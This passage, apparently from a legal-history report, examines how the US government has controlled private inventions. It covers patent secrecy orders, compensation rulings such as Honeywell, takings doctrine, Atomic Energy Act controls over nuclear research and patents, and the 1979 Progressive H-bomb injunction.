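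It is harder to show where the government got the idea. Section 183 covers use "resulting from" the applicant's disclosure, and the long dispute over Honeywell's night-vision patent centred on those words. Night-vision goggles amplify red and infrared light, so full-colour cockpit displays could overwhelm them. In October 1985 a company that later became part of Honeywell applied for a patent on a solution. According to Judge Braden (2012) in *Honeywell International, et al v. USA*, a Navy engineer named David McLure reviewed the application in March 1986 and warned that it disclosed a security vulnerability. He signed a statement that he would use what he had learned only for security purposes. The secrecy order followed in April and lasted until September 2000.

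McLure was also the Navy's voting member on a panel that was rewriting the military standard for cockpit lighting. The panel's minutes from April 1986 mentioned defining a "narrow band red." Ferdinand Reetz, another Navy engineer on the panel, did not remember the panel using that phrase before. The new standard, issued in August 1988, let some red light back into the cockpit. This looked to Honeywell like use of its application. The government could point out that Reetz had published a thesis on filtering cockpit light in 1983, and that he and other colleagues, rather than McLure, decided the Navy's technical position.

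In 2010 a federal appeals court held that Honeywell had standing to claim under the Act. It sent the case back to decide whether the government's use had to result from the disclosure (Finnegan, *Last Month at the Federal Circuit*, 2010). Judge Braden held that it did, because courts read a statute narrowly when it exposes the government to claims for money. The government was not liable under the Act, but it owed $1.9 million for infringing the patent (Flaherty, *Honeywell Wins $1.9M Award In Night Vision Patent Suit*, 2012).

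This reading leaves the owner of a secret invention with less protection than an ordinary patent holder. A patent infringer must normally pay even if they came up with the idea independently, but an agency that does so during a secrecy order owes nothing. Since reviewers promise not to use what they read, an owner may effectively have to prove that one of them broke that promise.

Once a patent issues, section 183 no longer applies to new government use of the invention. In *Hornback v. United States* (Judge Rader, 2010), Alton Hornback had applied in 1986 for a patent on a sensor, and the Air Force had it placed under a secrecy order from 1987 to April 1999. The patent issued in June 2000. An earlier judgment barred his claims for use up to July 2000, so he sought payment under section 183 for use after that date. The court held that another statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, already covered such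 use. It did not decide who pays for use between the end of a secrecy order and the issue of the patent, a gap of more than a year in Hornback's case.

### Patents the government may use without asking

Section 1498 applies to every American patent, whether or not it was ever secret. The government, or a contractor acting for it with its authorisation, may use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner cannot get a court order to stop the use and can only sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. Before 1910, according to the headnote to *U.S. v. Dubilier Condenser Corp* (1933), the claims court could award payment only where the government had expressly or implicitly agreed to pay.

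The court usually calculates the sum by estimating the royalty that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on when the use began. It applies that royalty to the relevant products and adds compensation for the delay in payment. After the 2012 ruling, the government agreed to pay Honeywell $75 million to end the case and received a permanent worldwide licence, according to Courthouse News. Honeywell received this money once it had a patent, but it received nothing under the Invention Secrecy Act for more than 14 years of secrecy.

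Britain has a similar power, known as Crown use. Under the Patents Act 1977, a government department, or a firm it authorises in writing, may use a patented invention for the services of the Crown without the owner's consent. The department pays on terms agreed with the owner or set by a court, but it pays no royalty if it had independently recorded or tried the invention before the patent's priority date. If a secrecy direction is holding back an application that is otherwise ready for grant, the department pays for use as though the patent existed, which is better for the owner than Braden's reading of the American Act. The minister may also make a payment for hardship caused by the secrecy itself, but does not have to.

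### Trade secrets and the Constitution

An owner who never applies for a patent cannot use section 183 or section 1498. Without a contract, the owner's main protection is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A taking can be an outright appropriation or a sufficiently severe restriction. In *James v. Campbell* (1881), the Supreme Court wrote that the government must pay to use a patented invention, just as it must pay to use private land.

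In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court held that trade secrets can also be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides, and the agency could disclose some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Court reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the right to exclude others, which the owner loses once others can see or use the secret.

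Whether Monsanto was entitled to payment depended on when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaching that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency might use companies' data. Monsanto submitted data on those terms in return for permission to sell pesticides, and could not reasonably expect greater protection. The Court also refused to block the programme, because the company could sue for compensation afterwards.

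A patent applicant is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. The applicant wants a benefit from the government, and applicants have had legal notice since 1951 that a secrecy order may follow. A company that keeps its discovery secret has made no such exchange, so it would have a stronger claim if the government forced it to hand the discovery over.

For restrictions, courts generally use the test from *Penn Central* (1978). New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Court considered how much the restriction cost the owner, how far it upset the owner's reasonable expectations for its investment, and what kind of government action it was. The owner lost, partly because it could still run the terminal as before.

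The first of these factors could weigh against a strict secrecy order, since the order can remove nearly all of an invention's commercial value. The other two favor the government. An inventor of military technology has reason to expect controls, and an order forbids disclosure without giving the government the invention. In Constant's case, the government compared its order to the temporary confinement of tuna boats to port after Pearl Harbor, which had not been a taking. Davis did not need to decide the point, because he held that section 183 covers losses for which the Constitution requires no payment.

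The Supreme Court treats physical appropriation more strictly. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal requirement that raisin growers set aside part of their crop, 47% in one year, for the government to sell or give away. The Court held that this was a taking regardless of the *Penn Central* factors, and that owners of movable goods have the same protection as owners of land. It distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that selling raisins is not a special benefit the government can grant in exchange for property.

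*Horne* would clearly apply if the government took a company's machines, but it applies less clearly to copying a file, because the owner still has the original. *Monsanto* fits copying better because the owner loses the power to exclude others, but it makes payment depend on what the government had led the owner to expect.

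## How the state came to control private nuclear work

American governments have seldom claimed title to private discoveries, but in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the federal government ownership of the material on which nearly all nuclear work depended. The government controlled the nuclear industry mainly through this ownership, and later by deciding who could hold the material and run the plants, although people now associate the act mostly with secrecy. Secrecy was most useful to the government at the research stage, when a company had ideas but no plant to license.

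### The monopoly of 1946

In December 1945, four months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill that became the first Atomic Energy Act. One of the bill's stated purposes was the "free dissemination of basic scientific information", and it let the government restrict technical information only under existing espionage law. But it banned private ownership of fissionable material and of the facilities that used it, and it assigned all patents on the use of such material to a new Atomic Energy Commission, which would compensate the inventors. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, described the bill's history in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations.

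The monopoly therefore came before the strict secrecy rules, which a Senate committee added over the next four months. News of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada had alarmed its members. The Secretary of War also told them that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information "discovered or developed by private persons". The committee changed "Dissemination" to "Control" in the title of the bill's section on information and created the category of Restricted Data, which the government reads as covering private information from the moment it exists.

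The Act became law on 1 August 1946. Section 5 made all fissionable material in the country the property of the Commission, including material lawfully produced in privately financed research, with just compensation to the former owner. Section 4 made the Commission the only owner of facilities for producing such material, apart from research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Act also barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons.

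A company could still think of a better reactor under this law, but it could not own the fuel, so the idea was worth little without the government's cooperation. Fissionable material suited a monopoly unusually well. Reactors and bombs could not work without it, and in 1946 only the government had plants that could make it in quantity. (Computing hardware may be the closest counterpart in AI.)

### What Congress relaxed, and what it kept

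By 1953 private industry was pressing for access to reactor technology, and Congress replaced the law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies build and own reactors under licence. The government still owned all "special nuclear material", which means plutonium and enriched uranium, so power companies had to lease their fuel. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 let companies own the material under licence and gave power companies until mid-1973 to take over ownership of their fuel.

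In terms of the five claims, the state moved from seizure to restriction. It gave up title to the material but still decided who could acquire it, what they could do with it and who could operate a reactor. The state probably lost little control, because it could attach conditions to licences and revoke them.

Congress also kept the power to take the property back. If Congress declares a war or a national emergency, Section 108 of the 1954 Act lets the Commission (whose licensing work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975) suspend any licence, recapture special nuclear material, and enter and operate a licensed plant. The government must pay just compensation for the damage. A President's declaration of emergency is not enough, and Congress has not declared war since 1942, so this power has probably never been available.

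Section 186 lets the Commission act without a declaration from Congress. When the Commission revokes a licence, it may immediately retake the special nuclear material. In cases of extreme importance to national defence or to public health and safety, it may recapture material or operate the plant before going through the usual procedures, and it must pay for its use of the plant. Both sections deal with physical things that the state already licenses, and neither requires the plant's engineers to stay and work for the government.

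### Nuclear patents

The 1954 Act opened most of the nuclear field to patents but excluded weapons. Under section 151, nobody can patent an invention "useful solely" in an atomic weapon. The section also revoked existing patents on such inventions and provided for just compensation. An inventor can patent something that has other uses, but the patent gives no rights over its use in weapons. Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, told the House committee that no private person could have a proprietary interest in weapon design information. Inventors could still patent reactors for ships, or methods of enriching uranium and producing plutonium, although these might contain Restricted Data and come under a secrecy order.

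Under the Atomic Energy Act, an inventor cannot lawfully keep a nuclear invention from the government by treating it as a trade secret. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must either apply for a patent or send the Energy Department a complete description within six months. If the inventor applies for a patent, the Patent Office must notify the department and let it see the application. The committee doubted that inventors had a real choice, since a patent application could lead to a secrecy order and a description sent to the department could lead to a finding that the invention contained Restricted Data.

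This makes disclosure to the state, the first of the five claims, a legal duty rather than a side effect of seeking a patent. The duty is also broad. In 1976 the Energy Department's predecessor gave the Patent Office a list of the applications it wanted to see, which covered all reactors, lasers of any power for separating isotopes or producing fusion, and equipment that used radioactive sources for pest control or food processing. The department asked for secrecy much less often. It renewed 1,117 secrecy orders in the year before the committee reported, only 76 of them on privately owned applications. Those 76 could still burden their owners heavily, because such orders lasted 11 years on average.

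Under Section 152, an invention useful in nuclear work belongs to the government if it was made under a contract or other "arrangement" with the Commission, or for the Commission's benefit, unless the government waives its claim. This applies even if the government spends no money, so a company could pay for all of its own research and still lose title to the results because of an agreement it had signed to do the work.

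Section 153 also gave the Commission power over patents it did not own. If an invention was of primary importance to nuclear work, the Commission could declare its patent "affected with the public interest", then use the invention and license it to others for a reasonable royalty. This compulsory licensing power covers only patents applied for before September 1979, so it is now almost entirely historical.

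The Patent Compensation Board, part of the Commission and later of the Energy Department, heard claims for payment. By 1980 it had considered 40 applications, only two of which included claims over secrecy orders. The board rejected one. The other claimant settled for $120,000 and assigned all rights in the invention to the government. The settlement agreement did not specify which of several claims the money was for.

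Fygi thought these provisions gave the department the tools to deal fairly with private inventors. But the committee noted that the Atomic Energy Act provides no compensation when an invention is classified as Restricted Data, and that the Invention Secrecy Act compensates only patent applicants. An inventor who obeyed the law by sending in a report instead of a patent application could apparently have no statutory claim for the loss.

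### The price of seeing the government's secrets

In the early 1950s the government held nearly all useful knowledge about reactors, and companies could not build an industry without it. In 1951 the Commission began letting some companies join study groups, and by the end of 1954 it had set up eighteen. A much more open system, the Access Permit Program, replaced this arrangement; Quist dates it to April 1955. Companies and individuals could get access to Restricted Data by showing a potential use for it in a business, trade or profession. Permit holders had to obtain security clearances for their staff and follow the Commission's rules for protecting the data.

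Access could also affect who owned the permit holder's later work. For example, an engineering firm might read classified reports on reactor fuel under a permit and then invent a better casing for fuel rods at its own expense. Without having to show that the firm had copied anything, the government could argue that the invention resulted from an arrangement with the Commission and so belonged to it under section 152.

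The Energy Department now gives up this claim in most cases. Under the access-permit rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, it waives any rights it "may have" under section 152 in inventions that result from such access. The phrase "may have" leaves unclear how strong those rights would have been.

The permit holder also waives some claims against the government. It keeps any invention that results from the access, but it cannot claim damages if the government puts the invention under a secrecy order. The waiver extends to the compensation that the Act otherwise provides when the government passes Restricted Data from a private patent application to another country. Each employee who will see the data must sign the same waiver.

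The terms are much stricter for isotope separation, the step that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. The permit holder must license its resulting patents and its unpatented trade secrets to the government at a reasonable royalty and, if the department asks, to other companies at home or abroad. It must report on its work every quarter, let officials inspect its equipment and data, and share the Restricted Data it develops only with those the department has approved. It also agrees not to charge the government royalties once someone other than a federal agency provides commercial enrichment in the United States. This condition appears to have been met in 1998, when the government sold its enrichment business.

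These terms apply "irrespective of whether access to DOE's restricted data information is desired". A company therefore needs an access permit even if it wants to use only its own secrets. The quoted phrase dates from the Commission's first attempt to control private research on centrifuges.

### Gas centrifuges, 1960 to 1967

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form very fast, which moves the slightly heavier atoms outwards and leaves the gas near the centre richer in uranium 235, the isotope used in bombs. In 1960 several American companies asked the Commission about starting research on this process. According to Hewlett, the Commission could not simply refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and the United States wanted its own companies to win the international market in nuclear technology. But if centrifuges worked well, other countries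 could make bomb material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide.

The Commission's staff first proposed giving companies access to classified centrifuge data in return for their results and a licence to use their inventions for a royalty. The staff saw that a company that didn't want the data would not have to agree to anything, and by November 1960 they were proposing to apply the terms to everyone in the field. Several companies questioned whether the government had any right to their technical data. The Commission kept the requirement and made it more explicit, adding the "irrespective" wording before the rule took effect in April 1961.

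By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were far ahead of the private companies, and its staff wanted to end private access to the Commission's centrifuge data. They also considered forbidding any private person to receive or pass on Restricted Data about centrifuges. They rejected the ban because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was depriving people of property without due process and compensation.

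The staff instead drafted a new regulation, Part 26, that openly covered privately generated Restricted Data. In 1965, a Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had given the Commission this power. When the Commission published drafts in 1967, the New York City Bar Association and others also objected on constitutional grounds. The Commission considered another revision in January 1969, sent the legal questions out for further study, and never issued the rule.

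While this argument continued, the Commission controlled the centrifuge companies by agreement. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House committee reprinted, describes four of them. They began under access permits. After the Commission removed centrifuges from the permit programme, they continued as government contractors under "no-funds" contracts, which paid them nothing but bound them to the security rules. In March 1967 the government decided that national security "would be best served" if privately sponsored centrifuge work stopped. All four companies complied, including one whose entire business was centrifuges.

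The government had required the companies to disclose their work and keep it secret, and had finally restricted the work completely. The access-permit rules had also entitled it to use the companies' inventions for a royalty. It did not take title, but that probably made little difference to the company with no other business. Franklin Parks, a lawyer for the Commission, had concluded in 1965 that the government would not have to pay for limiting the use of property in this way under Part 26.

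Cheh argues that the Act gave the Commission no authority to impose security rules on people who had no connection with the government. If she is right, the companies could have refused to sign. But they had strong reasons to sign even apart from the threat of prosecution. A company that hoped to sell enriched uranium would need the Commission's permission to build a plant and to hold the product, so winning a lawsuit over its research would not have been enough to let it start selling. Secrecy rules gave the Commission a reason to intervene, but its control over production probably explains much of why nobody resisted.

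### KMS Fusion, from 1969

The Commission had a harder case two years later, because the company's work did not depend on uranium or plutonium. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, had attended a fusion conference in the Soviet Union in 1968 at the Commission's request. He came back interested in using lasers to fuse hydrogen atoms and release energy. According to Scienceline (2015), the Commission was not interested in his ideas, so he asked the Defense Department for research money.

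His computer calculations started with a small sphere of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The laser would vaporise the surface, and the material flying outwards would push the rest inwards, compressing and heating the fuel. This was promising for a power station, but a hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel, using X-rays from a fission explosion. The Commission therefore regarded the work as potentially relevant to weapons.

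The idea was only partly a private discovery. Brueckner had advised the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew how hydrogen bombs worked. He told Wellerstein (2008), in *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, that he had not been looking for compression when he ran the calculations, though he accepted that his knowledge of bombs might have influenced his early designs. The government had also paid for the first studies. Brueckner remembered a grant from the Atomic Energy Commission, but the archive record for the American Institute of Physics' *Documents relating to the KMS Fusion Project, Inc., 1971-1984* lists a contract with the Defense Atomic Support Agency, which fits Scienceline's account better. The private contribution was money for further work from KMS Industries, a Michigan company. Its head, Keeve Siegel, had earlier founded Conductron, which made the radar-absorbing tiles.

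Brueckner told the Commission's director of classification, who advised him to apply for patents, about his results. In 1969 the Commission's security officials told him the work was classified and he had to stop. He and Siegel appealed to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, decided to let them proceed. Brueckner recalled in 2008 that the Commission had been strict but reasonable and had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that Brueckner's letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

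Part 26 would have given the Commission a standard procedure for such a case. Without it, Hewlett writes, the Commission returned to its 1950s practice of negotiating no-cost contracts, which gave it a legal basis for controlling the information. The conditions seem to have affected hiring as well as publication. Wellerstein found signs in Brueckner's papers that the project could employ only US citizens who had never worked on military laser projects. Brueckner did not remember either rule.

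The Commission decided what its own Livermore laboratory could publish and what a private company, in effect a competitor, could publish, and it did not restrict them equally. In September 1972 Livermore scientists published a paper on laser compression in *Nature*. Brueckner had no advance notice and was upset, because the Commission had not allowed him to publish similar ideas. His own patent application was under a secrecy order from October 1970 to October 1974.

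The Patent Office then refused Brueckner's application for a patent on fuel pellets under the ban on weapon patents, on the ground that the invention was useful solely in an atomic weapon. The Energy Department sided with Brueckner. In June 1980 an appeals court reversed the refusal because the pellets plainly had a use outside weapons. Brueckner received the patent in October 1981, more than eleven years after applying. He had assigned the rights to KMS and never made any money from the patent.

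By then the company was working for the government. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, describes contracts from 1976 and 1977 for laser experiments and for fuel targets, which KMS was particularly good at making. GAO credits the company with compressing a target in July 1973 and, on 1 May 1974, producing the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, both during its private phase. But in his early calculations Brueckner had underestimated the laser energy needed for ignition by a factor of about a thousand, and KMS asked the Commission for money shortly after producing the neutrons.

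The Commission had got KMS to disclose its work, keep it secret and accept restrictions, but had not obtained title to the company's main patent. It relied on the secrecy rules and a contract, because owning fissionable material gave it little hold over a company working with lasers and hydrogen. KMS is therefore the best evidence that secrecy could do more than support the licensing system. It is weaker evidence about true outsiders, because Brueckner already had ties to the weapons programme. The later contracts also gave the government use of KMS's skills, but it paid for them when the company needed money.

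### SILEX, 2001

In 1992 Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers. In 1996 USEC, the main American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process. USEC was a government corporation until it became private in 1998, so the process had a federal sponsor for part of its history. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) nevertheless described information about the process as privately generated. It announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified parts of that information as Restricted Data.

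This was the first decision under a rule that the department had adopted in 1998, according to Quist. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can decide that private information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The department must also tell the public that it has used the power. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that the department created the rule in response to public interest groups that had criticised the whole idea of private Restricted Data. The department's director of classification later recalled at least one case besides SILEX, involving a different method of enriching uranium with lasers, and Secrecy News corrected its claim that SILEX was the only one.

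An official described the SILEX decision as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. They had little reason to, because a company that plans to enrich uranium itself would want to keep the process a trade secret anyway. The owners also needed the Australian and US governments to cooperate, since the technology was moving from Australia to the United States under an agreement they had signed in 1999.

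Classification let the US government keep the SILEX uranium enrichment process secret, but did not give it ownership of the process or a right to use it. The Department of Energy must already have known the details in order to judge which parts were sensitive. Using SILEX to enrich uranium required a separate licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted in 2012 to General Electric-Hitachi for a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. It did so despite opposition from arms control advocates, including the Federation of American Scientists, who thought SILEX could help nuclear weapons spread. The company never built the plant.

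## The Progressive case of 1979

*The Progressive* was a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In March 1979 the US government sued to stop it from printing a freelance writer's article about the hydrogen bomb. The companies that had worked on centrifuges and laser fusion had given way to the Atomic Energy Commission partly because they needed its licences or its money. The magazine needed neither, so when its editors refused to withhold the article, officials had to ask a judge to block it.

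President Carter's classification order did not cover private work like this, so the government had to rely on the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act.

### How Morland wrote the article

DeVolpi, Marsh and two colleagues (1981) give the fullest account of the case in *Born Secret*, though not a neutral one. The four worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which receives Energy Department funding but does not design weapons. They reviewed the article before the government objected to it, and later gave evidence for the magazine.

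In 1978 the magazine's editors asked Howard Morland to write about government secrecy. They wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb mainly kept American citizens ignorant. Morland, a former air force captain who had taken only a few science courses at university, spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials, and visiting weapons factories and museums. He also tried out his conclusions on scientists, including two of the *Born Secret* group, who had no access to secrets about thermonuclear weapons and so felt free to comment.

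Not all of these sources were open to everyone. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics who supported the government in the case, pointed out that Morland had got into many sensitive installations that would never have admitted a visitor from South Africa or Argentina.

In February 1979 Sam Day, the managing editor, sent a draft to the four Argonne scientists. They found technical errors and some ideas that were new to them and seemed plausible. The draft contained no sizes, proportions or other quantities, and they thought a country starting from it would still need a programme costing billions of dollars. Most of them saw no harm in publishing. One, George Stanford, warned Day that the article might remove some of the bomb's mystique and prompt a government to begin research it would not otherwise have tried. Day replied that removing the mystique was one of the main reasons to publish.

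### From draft to injunction

The government received the article from two sources. Ron Siegel, a graduate student who had a review copy, gave it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens phoned the magazine to urge the editors not to print it. When they refused, he passed the draft to the Energy Department and told the editors he had done so. The editors then sent the department a copy themselves, though no law required them to. According to the findings of Warren (1979) in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, it arrived on 27 February with a letter from Day asking officials to check its technical accuracy.

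On 1 March the department's general counsel phoned the editors and asked them not to publish. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary of energy, met them and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer answered that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly got a restraining order. The government sued on 8 March. The local federal judge stepped aside, and Robert Warren, a judge from Milwaukee, granted a temporary restraining order on 9 March.

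Warren heard the main argument on 26 March and tried to avoid deciding it. He offered to appoint five mediators (two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge) who would report in ten days on which passages to cut. If either side refused, he would issue a preliminary injunction, which would ban publication until a full trial. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a press report of 28 March, says the magazine's lawyers and editors unanimously rejected the proposal. Warren issued the injunction on the day of the hearing. He also ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article and to store its notes, sketches and tapes of restricted information safely.

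### When a court may stop publication

American courts had almost never blocked publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut a Minneapolis newspaper for its attacks on local officials. The Court allowed that a few such prior restraints might be lawful. Its examples came from wartime, when a government could stop someone from obstructing recruitment or from publishing the number and location of troops or the sailing dates of troop ships, which an enemy could use to sink a ship within the week.

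Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Rudenstine (1991), a law professor, describes this as the first time the national government had sought to restrain the press on national security grounds from publishing information the press already had. The courts resolved the case in sixteen days, and the Supreme Court held that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. The justices in the majority wrote separately and did not agree on a single test. The best-known test, from Justice Stewart's opinion, which Justice White joined, requires the government to show that publication will "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

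The magazine relied on the 1971 Pentagon Papers decision, but Warren gave three reasons why it did not help. The Pentagon Papers were historical, covering events three to twenty years old. The government had given no convincing reason why publishing them would affect national security, other than that it might cause embarrassment. And in the magazine's case, a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, prohibited the disclosure.

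The difference in age is real, since a technical idea does not become outdated as a diplomatic cable does. The point about embarrassment is less fair to the 1971 decision. Stewart wrote that he was convinced the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted against the injunction because he could not say that damage would surely follow. Warren called the statute the "most vital" difference, and White's 1971 opinion gives him some support, because White based his vote partly on the lack of express authority from Congress for such a ban. But while a statute can supply authority, it cannot make the harm more certain or permit a restraint that the First Amendment forbids.

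### The government's case and the magazine's answers

The government's argument had three premises:

1. The article contained Restricted Data.
2. The Act forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and lets a court stop the disclosure in advance.
3. Publication would do grave and irreparable harm, so the First Amendment did not protect it.

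The magazine answered the claim about Restricted Data by saying that everything in the article was already public and that any diligent person could find it. The government replied that the article contained a core of information nobody had published before. It also made the broader argument that a writer could create classified information by drawing together facts from public sources, if the result was dangerous enough.

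Warren found that the article contained unpublished concepts, so he did not need to rely on the broader argument, though he had some sympathy for it. Morland had needed skill to recognise what was relevant and to guess correctly, and Warren compared him to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren did not discuss whether Congress could make a private writer's conclusions secret from birth. He applied the Act's definition to them and held that it was neither vague nor too broad in this case.

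On the second premise, the editors denied having reason to believe that the article would injure the country. Erwin Knoll, the editor, swore that he was "totally convinced" it would benefit the United States by showing that national security did not depend on secrecy. His lawyers asked how publishing facts that other nations already had could help those nations. Warren held that the defendants did have reason to believe the article would injure the country, and that the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covered printing it in a magazine. His findings record the warnings that officials gave the editors on 1 and 2 March, but he did not say whether the warnings alone would have been enough. If an official warning is enough to give a writer "reason to believe", the government can supply that part of the offence itself by issuing one.

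The argument over harm mattered most. The Secretaries of State and Defense swore that publication would help thermonuclear weapons spread. The magazine answered that this was conjecture and that the country was not at war. Warren agreed that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and develop the weapon sooner. Only five countries had it, more than a quarter of a century after the first American test. Since a nuclear war could begin without warning, he considered publishing the article comparable to publishing the troop movements in *Near*.

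Warren then weighed the two possible mistakes and saw a "disparity of risk" between them. A mistaken ban would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct it, whereas wrongly refusing to impose one could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

This reasoning compares the worst outcomes on each side without accounting for how likely they are. Under that approach, the government would win almost any case about nuclear weapons, because it can nearly always describe some path from a disclosure to a war. Stewart's test prevents this by requiring that the damage "surely" result. Warren's formal findings do not establish that certainty either. He found that the article "could materially reduce" the time certain countries would need, and then that it "will result" in direct and immediate damage, without explaining why the damage was certain if the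 reduction in time was only possible.

### The scientists' evidence

Warren had to decide a technical dispute from affidavits, with eminent physicists on both sides. He relied particularly on Bethe, who swore that sizeable parts of the article should be classified as Restricted Data. Bethe believed that the concepts it described did not appear in the public literature and were unknown to scientists outside government weapons programmes. The magazine's May issue printed extracts from the affidavits in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One passage describes the article as "more comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything published on the subject, and Warren's findings repeat the sentence almost word for word.

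The defence also had experts with inside knowledge. Day collected affidavits from more than half a dozen prominent scientists in California, including Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Kidder had once held extensive responsibility for designing thermonuclear weapons. Theodore Postol, another of the Argonne four, swore that everything in the article appeared to follow from well-known physics. A government expert replied that the material Postol cited did not "compel" anyone to derive all the essential principles.

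These witnesses were partly answering different questions. Bethe mainly argued that nobody had published the ideas, which a court can check by reading. Postol argued that a competent physicist could work them out, which depends on the physicist. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which supported the magazine, suggested that Warren appoint his own panel of experts, but he declined because he thought it would only add more opinions to those he had. DeVolpi and colleagues complain that many people who filed affidavits had not read the article, and that many who had were not qualified to judge it.

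Before the lawsuit, a foreign reader could not have known whether Morland had guessed right, but the government said in its public affidavits that he essentially had. DeVolpi and three colleagues pointed this out in a letter to Senator John Glenn, whose subcommittee dealt with nuclear proliferation. The subcommittee sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, published it anyway.

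### Weapons reports on a public shelf

That spring a researcher working for the ACLU looked through the public section of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He found reports on thermonuclear weapons that the Energy Department had declassified by mistake. Knoll said in a talk recorded by MPR (1979) that one of them had been on the public shelves for at least three years. On 11 June the two sides agreed in writing that this report revealed all three ideas that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

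The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he heard the argument in a closed session on 12 June. The defendants did not attend the closed hearings because they had refused security clearances, according to a draft history by Morland; their lawyers accepted clearances and attended.

Warren turned the magazine down three days later. He held that the reports were not "in the public domain", even though members of the public could have read them. He relied on a 1975 appeals court decision about classified information in a book, which held that such information becomes public only through official disclosure. The court had reasoned that readers discount rumours but believe an official who is in a position to know. Warren treated the declassification as an error that did not bind the government. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had seen the reports. He also found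 recent newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the same ideas too speculative to count.

The 1975 reasoning seems to support the opposite conclusion here. A government laboratory's weapons report is highly authoritative, and a foreign agent who found it would have had little reason to doubt it, despite any error in declassifying it. Warren's answer was sounder on the narrower question of what the injunction could still achieve. The article might still have told foreign governments something new if none had found the reports before the library removed them, but by then the government's argument depended on that chance.

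The case had also narrowed by the time of the ruling. Warren now said he had found in March that two of the three ideas might already have been public, so the injunction had in effect protected only the third.

### The Hansen letter

The magazine had appealed, but both the appeals court and the Supreme Court refused to speed up the case. Three appeals judges heard it in Chicago in mid-September. By then the government was also arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. If accepted, that argument would have weakened Stewart's test for anything a scientist or engineer might write.

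Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in Mountain View, California, made the appeal pointless. As a hobby, he had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He submitted the entries to the Energy Department for clearance, and the first design that the department classified would win. From his reading and the material that people sent him, he wrote his own description of a hydrogen bomb without having seen Morland's. He included it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, partly to show how much an amateur could deduce. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted certain prominent scientists and officials who, he claimed, had revealed more.

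The department classified the letter and got a temporary restraining order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing it. The *Chicago Tribune* told the government it planned to publish parts of the letter and challenged officials to stop it. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in the magazine's home city, printed the letter before anyone could stop it.

An injunction binds the people named in the lawsuit and those who act with them, and Hansen was in neither group. Each time someone else reconstructed the material, the government needed a new order against a new defendant, whom it had to find before publication. Similarly, a patent secrecy order does not bind a second inventor who has the same idea independently. But secrecy orders seldom attract publicity, whereas curious physicists and journalists across the country had learned from this injunction that there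 was something to look for.

The government dropped both cases within days, saying that Hansen's letter had already revealed the information it wanted to protect. On 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) as moot, because a judgment would no longer have had any practical effect. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article unaltered in its November issue, about six months late.

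The Harvard Crimson reported in September that the Justice Department had opened a preliminary criminal inquiry into violations of the court orders and the Atomic Energy Act. Officials also worried about the court file. According to a press report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, the government's lawyers said that some of their sealed filings were more sensitive than the article. In September 1980 the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

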